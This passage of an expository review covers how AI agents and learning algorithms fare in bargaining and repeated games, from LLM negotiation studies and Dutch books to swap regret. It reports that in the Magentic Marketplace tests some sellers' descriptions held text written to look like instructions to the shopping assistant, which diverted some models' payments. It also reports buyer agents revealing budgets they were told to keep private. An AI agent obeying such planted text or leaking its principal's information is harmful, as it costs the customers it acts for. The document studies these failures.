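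Buyers with generous budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, although they knew what it was. Often the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller raised the price to match. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid this way. The buyers that overpaid gave away information and bargained badly, and the seller's suggestion may also have swayed them. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

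Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weaker bargaining, which is probably part of the reason. But some of the gap is automatic, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only stay within its budget by getting a discount.

### Losing money and losing a share of the gain

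An agent can avoid every losing deal and still bargain badly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore scores agents separately on refusing every price that would mean a loss and on winning a large share of the gain from trade, the total benefit the two sides divide between them.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured both in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. They had to agree on how many units the retailer would order and what it would pay. Only the retailer knew whether to expect high or low demand. Both sides' prompts contained all the other facts, including the payoff formulas, and an instruction to refuse any deal with a negative expected profit.

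| Strength | Alibaba's model | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
| Middle | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| Strongest | Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 |

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest models made a loss-making deal in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle ones in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. Nearly all of these deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason at length before answering.

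Buyers accepted loss-making deals more often than sellers did (5.1% of the time versus 1.4%), even though buyers had better information. A seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs. A buyer had to work out its average sales under uncertain demand, and most of the bad deals came from buyers who miscalculated and overestimated their revenue.

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, and every negotiation ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 held out slightly longer before agreeing. Both models had the same information when they played the same role, and they rarely accepted deals at a loss, so this is the clearest case of a weaker agent doing worse simply because it bargains less well.

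Persuasion may still have played a part, because the agents exchanged messages as well as offers. When Liang and Xu repeated the negotiations between copies of the same model with numerical offers only, GPT-5-mini's share of the gain as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Messages therefore affect how the gain is split, but they did not run this test with GPT-5-mini against GPT-5.2.

The stronger model doesn't always win the larger share of the gain when the two models come from different companies. The next table shows the share GPT-5.2 kept as a buyer.

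| Seller | GPT-5.2's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| A copy of GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% |

Qwen3-Max is Alibaba's strongest model in the study, yet it gave up more to GPT-5.2 than GPT-5-mini did. These results fit the relational view, since one buyer's share varied by nearly 30 percentage points depending on the seller.

The terms of the negotiation mattered even more than the models. Each agent knew how quickly both sides' profits would shrink with each extra round. In the negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer kept about 67% of the gain when delay hurt the seller more, and about 26% when delay hurt the buyer more. Swapping the two models' roles changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points.

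The models also failed to take full advantage of a strong position. In equilibrium, a buyer who loses a lot from delay should keep only about 13% of the gain against a patient seller. When the models negotiated with copies of themselves, such buyers kept 40%. An agent in a theoretically weak position can therefore still get reasonable terms if its opponent doesn't press hard enough.

### Early offers and dishonest sellers

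*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers among restaurants and building contractors. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, told each assistant to meet all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. When the assistants could choose from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result.

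When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

The assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A seller could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from improving its price. This test measured how often assistants took the first offer, not how much money they lost by doing so, and an assistant loses nothing if the later offers are no better. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer helps explain the poor results with long lists, because an assistant that contacts unsuitable businesses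 is more likely to receive a bad offer first.

An assistant that doesn't wait for other offers is searching badly and has less information than it could have had. This is a fault in its method rather than its preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a bias towards the first offer.

The tests of dishonest sellers isolate persuasion better because Bansal and colleagues changed only how a business described itself. They compared the payments it received with those under an honest description. The dishonest descriptions contained false claims about credentials or popularity, alarming claims about competitors, or text written to look like instructions to the assistant.

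Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most, although Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes followed the strongest false instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

The business didn't need great ability to do this, since anyone could copy the text. It also didn't need the assistant to have inconsistent preferences. Bales observed that fraud in general works on victims with consistent preferences too. An assistant that believes a false health warning about a competitor may choose sensibly given that belief. Favoring a restaurant for an award is harder to defend when the customer asked only for certain dishes, certain amenities and a low price.

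### How often preferences run in circles

None of these trading experiments measured whether the models' preferences were consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Utility Engineering* for 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then calculated how likely a model's choices among three random events were to form a cycle.

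A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest. But 500 events make about 20.7 million groups of three. If only half a percent of these were cyclic, there would be more than 100,000 cycles, and a trader needs just one. Many of the cycles would probably involve near ties, where the model would pay little to swap.

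The method also removes one kind of inconsistency before counting. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever they listed as option A. It reliably chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always picking A meant the model was indifferent, so they averaged its answers over both orders. This made the choices fit a single ranking much better.

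The interpretation is plausible, but a trader can choose the order of the options. He could offer $3,000 as option A to a model that has the car, and then offer the car back as option A for $3,001. If the model kept picking A, it would lose a dollar each time. Averaging over both orders would hide this. Mazeika and colleagues didn't offer the models any trades, so we don't know whether the models would behave this way with real money.

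Other researchers have found similar consistency, with exceptions. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models mostly avoided cycles, with violations only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the ranking method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. But the paper also describes a gap between the preferences models state and how they behave, so stated rankings are a weak guide to what a trader could get from a model.

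*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found less orderly choices when models had to weigh values against each other in moral dilemmas. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen-Plus preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time and conformity to stimulation 80% of the time, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. These preferences don't form a complete cycle, because an evenly split model may or may not make the swap a trader needs, like the customer who can't rank an apple and an orange.

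Whether choices like these count as consistent depends on the standard. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards. The weaker one requires a model's choices to match a single ranking at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. A model that follows its ranking 70% of the time meets only the weaker standard.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the inconsistencies are random noise around one ranking. If they were, a model that chose x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time would choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule more often than noise could explain. But a model that chose x over z only 60% of the time would break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle, so these violations don't by themselves give a trader a money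 pump.

### Dutch books against language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share was to rise or fall by various amounts the next day, with each question in a separate session. They measured how inconsistent the probabilities were by calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those odds.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall in a share's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. A bettor could buy two tickets, one paying $1 on a fall and the other $1 on a rise, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a $1 ticket on either outcome for 81.67 cents. He would make about 3.3 cents whatever the share did, or 1.1 cents per dollar of face value across the three tickets. He needs no opinion about the share, so this meets Rabinowicz's equal-knowledge condition.

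The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, but its figure was lower than those of much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models with more consistent probabilities tended to make more accurate forecasts, but the models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy.

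When Andrews and Sarkar questioned GPT-OSS-120B in different ways, irrelevant remarks made it less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Even a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. A bettor could therefore use small talk to create an inconsistency and then profit from it, so persuasion and sure loss aren't always separate explanations.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions together almost eliminated the guaranteed profit. This supports Rabinowicz's argument that an agent is open to a sure loss only if it decides issue by issue. Language models often decide this way because they answer different users in separate conversations and can't compare the answers.

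These profits are calculations, since nobody placed any bets and the models never had the chance to refuse one. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick and colleagues went further in 2025 by constructing both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. A trader who looks for inconsistencies can therefore find some to exploit. But this doesn't show that inconsistency explains the losses in ordinary trade, where the stronger agents weren't looking for any.

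Comparing results across studies doesn't settle whether cyclic preferences lead to worse prices either. Mazeika and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen2.5 models. Larger models had fewer preference cycles and got better prices, but they are also better at arithmetic and at following instructions, which could explain the better prices even if the cycles had no effect. A direct test would compare two traders facing the same weak model, one who knows which of the model's preferences form cycles and one who can only haggle.

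## What protects a weaker learner from a more farsighted opponent

Most of the deals in these trading experiments were single sales, but an advertiser who bids for search engine ad space faces the same seller thousands of times, often through a program that learns from past results. The seller can study how the program learns and plan a year of prices around it. The advertiser can't plan that far ahead, so she needs a learning method that protects her from a seller who can.

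### The learner and the optimizer

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, model the problem as a repeated game between a learner and an optimizer. In each of T rounds, the two choose their moves at the same time and then see the result. The learner follows a fixed rule that turns past results into probabilities for its next move. The optimizer may know this rule and plan all T rounds against it, but it can't foresee the learner's random draws. The two players' interests may partly agree.

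The Stackelberg value is the most that the optimizer can earn per round by announcing fixed probabilities for its moves and keeping to them, if the learner plays a best response and breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. In a zero-sum game, it equals the value of the game. In other games, it is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in any equilibrium, and often higher.

The optimizer can get almost its Stackelberg value from any learner that eventually finds the best response to a steady opponent. Deng and colleagues prove that, if none of the learner's actions is redundant, the optimizer only has to repeat its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has no ties to break. So such a learner can't hold the optimizer below the Stackelberg value. It can only try to stop an optimizer that changes strategy partway through from earning more. A learning rule is non-manipulable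 if the optimizer gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy.

### Why low external regret is not enough

The usual standard for a learning rule is external regret, or how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. Let a_t and b_t be the optimizer's and the learner's moves in round t, and let u be the learner's payoff.

External regret = the maximum, over single actions b′, of Σ [u(a_t, b′) − u(a_t, b_t)]

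A rule has low external regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights, a popular rule of this kind, gives higher probability to actions that would have done better so far. According to *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), its average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of actions and payoffs range from 0 to h. A rule must randomise to achieve low regret, because an opponent who can predict each move can make it a bad one.

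In a zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to protect the learner. At least one of the learner's actions earns the value of the game or more against the overall frequencies of the optimizer's moves. Low regret means the learner does almost as well as that action, so in the long run it gets what equilibrium play would have guaranteed, without computing an equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues give a game with different payoffs where this protection fails. In the version below, each cell shows the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

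| Optimizer plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 points a round. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most zero against any of the three columns.

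Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights and several other standard rules come close to doing this, and researchers call such rules mean-based. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The middle columns of the next table show the total each action would have earned the learner by the end of each period.

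| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Left | Middle | Right | Optimizer's winnings in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 points a round instead of zero. The learner makes 50 points in the first period, loses them in the second and earns nothing in the third. No single action would have earned more than zero over the whole game, so the learner's external regret is zero. But Middle would have earned it a point in each of the last 450 rounds. The learner keeps playing Right because it still counts the 500 points that Middle would have lost in the first half.

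If the optimizer had used its Stackelberg strategy throughout, the learner would have played Right and also earned nothing, so the manipulation left it no worse off than in that case. The learner only missed the 450 points it could have collected by responding well. Non-manipulability limits the optimizer's gain, which does not always equal the learner's loss.

### An auction that takes the bidder's whole surplus

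In an auction, the seller's extra revenue can come directly from the buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In one example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, in random order. A fixed price earns the seller at most 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. Prices of 25 cents, 50 cents and $1 all achieve this.

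The seller lets the buyer choose between bidding $1 and staying out. If she bids, she gets the item free in the first 600 rounds and pays the full dollar in the last 600. She uses a mean-based rule and keeps a separate record for each value.

| Value of the item to her | Gain per free item | Loss per item at $1 | When she stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 75 cents | After round 800 |
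| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | At the end |
| $1 | $1 | 0 | At the end |

She buys in every round from 601 to 800, which brings the seller $200. After that she buys in half of the rounds, which brings in another $200. The seller makes $400, a third more than any fixed price would earn. When the item is worth 25 or 50 cents to her, the early gains and the later losses cancel exactly.

The seller can take almost $600, which is everything the items are worth to the buyer, by offering several possible bids and timing when each becomes expensive. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against any mean-based buyer. The seller can set up the scheme in advance, without knowing how often the buyer has each value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers.

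Braverman and colleagues argue that repeatedly paying $1 for something worth 50 cents is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a brief exception. She can partly protect herself by never bidding more than the item is worth to her. This stops the seller from taking everything, but in the same example he can still make $350 by starting with a minimum bid of 50 cents and later lowering it to 25.

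When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to stop after round 800, as she did when it was worth 25 cents. Braverman and colleagues built a rule that also keeps this kind of regret low. If the buyer uses it, the seller can't do better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is a similar measure for actions. It is the most the learner could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action and playing it every time the learner had played the original.

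Swap regret = the maximum, over rules π that assign a replacement to each action, of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)]

External regret covers only the rules that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large. In the 1,000-round game, the best replacement rule keeps Left and changes Right to Middle, which gains 450 points. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, although its external regret is zero.

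Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action. Each round, it picks one copy at random and plays the action that copy recommends. It sets the probabilities so that, for example, it is exactly as likely to consult the copy for Right as to play Right. That copy then learns whether another action would have been better in the rounds when the learner played Right. With k actions, the learner may need k times as many rounds to reach a given bound on its average regret.

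A learner of this kind would escape the trap in the example. Once it started playing Right, it would judge Right by those rounds alone, find that Middle would have earned a point each time, and soon switch. The optimizer would then lose 2 points a round.

Deng and colleagues prove that this holds in every two-player game with a finite number of actions. We can group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimizer played each of its moves with some frequency. If the learner's swap regret is zero, Right must be a best response to those frequencies, because otherwise the learner would have done better by playing another action in those rounds. The optimizer could therefore have earned the same average by announcing those frequencies and keeping to them, so its average in those rounds can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every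 other group, and so of the whole match.

If the learner's average swap regret is a small r instead of zero, Hartline shows that the optimizer can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most C × r, where C depends on the game. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) proves a similar bound for relationships in which one side sets the terms and the other responds.

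Deng and colleagues needed three actions for their example because with two, low external regret already implies low swap regret. The only replacement rule that swap regret then adds to external regret is exchanging the two actions, and the gain from that equals the gain from always playing one action plus the gain from always playing the other.

Forgetting old records sooner isn't enough to protect the learner, even though old records caused the trouble in the example. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learning rule that has low external regret over every stretch of rounds, and a game in which an optimizer still earns half a point a round against it, more than the Stackelberg value of a third of a point.

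According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), a learning rule for two-player games has low swap regret exactly when it is non-manipulable and has low external regret. Non-manipulability by itself does little to protect the learner. A player who always chooses rock is non-manipulable, because the optimizer can do no better than play paper every round.

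### The menu that a learning rule offers

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) treats a learning rule as a menu of outcomes from which the optimizer chooses. An outcome lists how often each pair of moves occurs over the whole match, which is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. The menu contains every outcome an optimizer could bring about in the long run, and all weighted averages of these outcomes.

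In the 1,000-round game, the optimizer chose an outcome with Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5%, and Bottom and Right in 45%. The optimizer therefore played Bottom whenever the learner played Right. Right is a bad reply to Bottom, so a learner with low swap regret doesn't allow this outcome.

All rules with low swap regret have the same menu. By the argument about groups of rounds, each outcome on that menu is a blend of simpler ones, in which the optimizer mixes its moves in fixed proportions and the learner plays a best response. The optimizer can bring about any of these simpler outcomes against a learner with low swap regret, or even just low external regret, by keeping to those proportions, adjusted slightly to break ties. The menu of every rule with low external regret therefore includes the shared menu, and may give the optimizer extra choices.

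The learner may not know the optimizer's payoffs, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare learning rules across all the payoffs the optimizer could have. One rule dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much in every case and clearly more in some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it. They prove that every rule with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal, but that other rules dominate multiplicative weights in large classes of games.

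This doesn't identify a single best rule, because infinitely many menus are Pareto-optimal. A learner can start with the shared menu and add other outcomes that have low external regret, as long as the outcomes that are worst for the learner remain the same. Some optimizers may then choose an added outcome that is better for both players. Rules that dominate multiplicative weights often have one of these larger menus instead of the shared one. A learner with some idea of the optimizer's aims can choose additions that suit those aims. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), by the same three researchers, studies which rule is best when the learner knows only how likely the optimizer is to have various payoffs.

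### When a manipulable learner does better

*Menus*, a survey of this research by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, describes low swap regret as an "optimal" commitment for robust learning against a strategic opponent. But some learners would earn more if they could be manipulated, and *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) finds such cases among employers and workers.

Suppose a job is worth $100 to an employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries, and pays a bonus only for success.

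| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the worker | Smallest bonus that makes this effort worthwhile | Employer's average profit at that bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | $3 | $10 | $27 |
| Moderate | 50% | $13 | $50 | $25 |
| Full | 100% | $50.50 | $75 | $25 |

The best fixed bonus is $10. Over 300 jobs the employer makes $8,100, and the worker only breaks even.

Now suppose the worker learns by a mean-based rule, and the employer pays a $75 bonus for each of the first 200 jobs and nothing for the last 100. The worker makes a full effort on the first 200. After the bonus stops, the average bonus on the worker's record falls only gradually, from $75 to $50, so moderate effort still looks best, and the worker keeps making it without a bonus. The employer earns 200 × $25 + 100 × $50 = $10,000. The worker earns 200 × $24.50 − 100 × $13 = $3,600.

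The employer and the worker both do better than with the best fixed bonus, even though the employer exploits the worker over the last 100 jobs. A worker with low swap regret would stop trying soon after the bonus ended, so the employer would have no reason to offer $75 and would go back to $10. Like the four-state machine in the prisoner's dilemma, the manipulable worker benefits from being predictable. Braverman and colleagues had asked whether a buyer could ever gain this way.

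The Stackelberg outcome itself may be poor for the learner. In the auction, a seller who charges 25 cents every round makes $300, and the buyer also gains $300. If he charges just under $1, he makes almost the same amount and she gains almost nothing. A buyer with the safer learning rule limits him to about $300 but can't influence which price he picks.

Regret is also calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, whenever a learner cooperates, it would have earned at least one more point by defecting against the same move. A learner with low external regret must therefore defect in nearly every round. Against tit-for-tat it averages about 1 point per round, when always cooperating would have earned it 3.

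### How long the protection takes

Hartline gives an example in which a learner with low swap regret becomes safe only very slowly. The optimizer earns a point when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. When the optimizer plays Up, the learner earns slightly more from Right than from Left, say 0.01 points. When the optimizer plays Down, the learner earns nothing. The Stackelberg value is zero, because Right is the learner's best response to any strategy that includes Up. But if the optimizer always plays Up and the learner plays Left half the time, the learner loses only 0.005 points a round while the optimizer gains half a point.

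If the learner knows only that its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound for a rule with two actions takes about 222,000 rounds to guarantee an average swap regret of at most 0.005. The learner may reach that level sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

For a single round, the bound is larger than the whole range of payoffs, so it doesn't rule out any loss. Someone who sells a house far too cheaply in the first of a million rounds will have a tiny average regret by the end, even though the house is gone. The theory also assumes that every round offers the same moves, however badly earlier rounds went. It therefore offers no protection in a one-off or irreversible deal, such as the sale of the folding bicycle.

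An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs also needs time to find a good strategy. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), it can come close to the Stackelberg value fairly quickly against any learner with low swap regret, but against some mean-based learners it may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Low swap regret can therefore help an optimizer reach the Stackelberg value, even though it stops the optimizer from getting more.

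### Private information and budgets

Swap regret becomes ambiguous when players have private information or make several moves in sequence. Suppose a bidder finds out whether an item is worth a lot or a little to her, and then bids high or low. If she bids high half the time in both cases, she may be tossing a coin between two plans, always bidding high and always bidding low. Or she may be tossing it between bidding high only when the item is worth a lot and bidding high only when it is worth a little. Both mixtures produce the same bid frequencies, but replacing the plan of always bidding high would change only the first.

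In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called profile swap regret, which avoids the ambiguity. They split the long-run outcome into parts where both players use a fixed strategy, then add up what the learner could have gained by switching to a best response in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total that any such split gives. They prove that a rule is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

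They also give a practical rule that keeps profile swap regret low, and *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes a much simpler one. But calculating this regret from the record of a finished match is NP-hard, so a learner can have the guarantee even though nobody can easily measure its regret in a particular match.

Budgets cause a different difficulty, because an advertiser with a fixed sum doesn't know whether to spend it now or save it for better opportunities. No rule can keep her external regret low against every sequence of prices, but Fikioris and colleagues found a rule that never overspends, is non-manipulable by the standard of a Stackelberg value adjusted for budgets, and has low regret whenever the optimizer plays steadily. The adjusted value allows for an optimizer with its own budget using two strategies in sequence, since it may do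 better by spending heavily for part of the time and little for the rest.

### Several learners at once

An online marketplace may have many sellers, each with its own pricing program, and an owner who sets the rules. Collina and colleagues proved in November 2026 that an optimizer can sometimes manipulate several learners together even though each has low swap regret.

In one example, an optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner scores a point for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer scores a point when the learners differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction and draw their moves independently. If the optimizer chooses at random with fixed probabilities, chance imbalances between 0s and 1s push both learners in the same direction, so they agree more than half the time. If it alternates between 0 and 1, no imbalance builds up, and the learners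 differ in about half the rounds.

The proof guarantees the optimizer only about a hundred-thousandth of a point more per round than it could get from any fixed strategy, but this gain doesn't shrink over time. A learner that noticed the alternation could win every round. But a learner can have low swap regret without noticing it, because swap regret compares the learner's play only with fixed replacements for its actions.

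If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner with low swap regret. Competing sellers may not trust one another enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share. Collina and colleagues found rules that protect the learners without shared secrets. In every round, each learner computes the same equilibrium of a specially constructed game and plays its own part.

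These computations can take impractically long in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method is always fast. They construct a game in which the optimizer profits whenever one of the learners could gain by changing its action alone, so the learners are safe only at an equilibrium. A fast method of protecting them in every game could therefore also find equilibria quickly in any two-player game, which standard assumptions in complexity theory rule out. The joint protection also requires every learner to follow the scheme, though if one departs from it, each of the others can still keep its own swap regret low.

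### How low swap regret differs from coherence

Suppose a learner's beliefs and preferences are coherent in the philosophers' sense. She believes the optimizer draws every move independently from the same unknown probabilities, updates this belief by the laws of probability, and always maximises her expected payoff. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't construct a Dutch book against her.

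In the 1,000-round game, she would predict the optimizer's next move from the frequencies of its past moves and lose to the same trick that beats the mean-based learner. The optimizer never plays Top from about round 550 to the end, but her estimate of the chance that it will falls only from 91% to 50% over those rounds.

A learner's forecasts can be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and still be badly calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other percentages. As Fikioris and colleagues recall, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that a learner who plays a best response to calibrated forecasts has low swap regret. Against a farsighted opponent, the learner therefore needs forecasts that are not only coherent but also fit what has actually happened.

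A learner can also have low swap regret without beliefs about its opponent. But it needs a fixed payoff for every outcome, because regret is a sum of payoffs. The coffee drinker with circular preferences has no such payoffs, so she could not calculate her regret.

| | Coherent beliefs and preferences | Low swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Credences that obey the laws of probability, and preferences without cycles | Fixed payoffs, randomised choices and learning from past results |
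| What it prevents | A sure loss | An optimizer earning more than the Stackelberg value in the long run |
| Against whom | Opponents who know no more than the agent | Any single optimizer, however farsighted, that can't predict the learner's random draws |
| When it applies | From the first bet | Over many rounds of the same game |

Like Oesterheld and colleagues' agent, a learner that has low external regret and can always refuse to bet loses nothing on average in the long run, even if its prices are inconsistent. But a bookmaker could still make a large profit from it in the first few rounds.

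Low swap regret also takes less computing than coherence. Even a logical inductor, which falls short of full coherence, must do more computing than all the traders it guards against. A learner with k actions that uses Blum and Mansour's construction updates only k² weights in each round, and its guarantee stays the same if its single opponent gets a faster computer.
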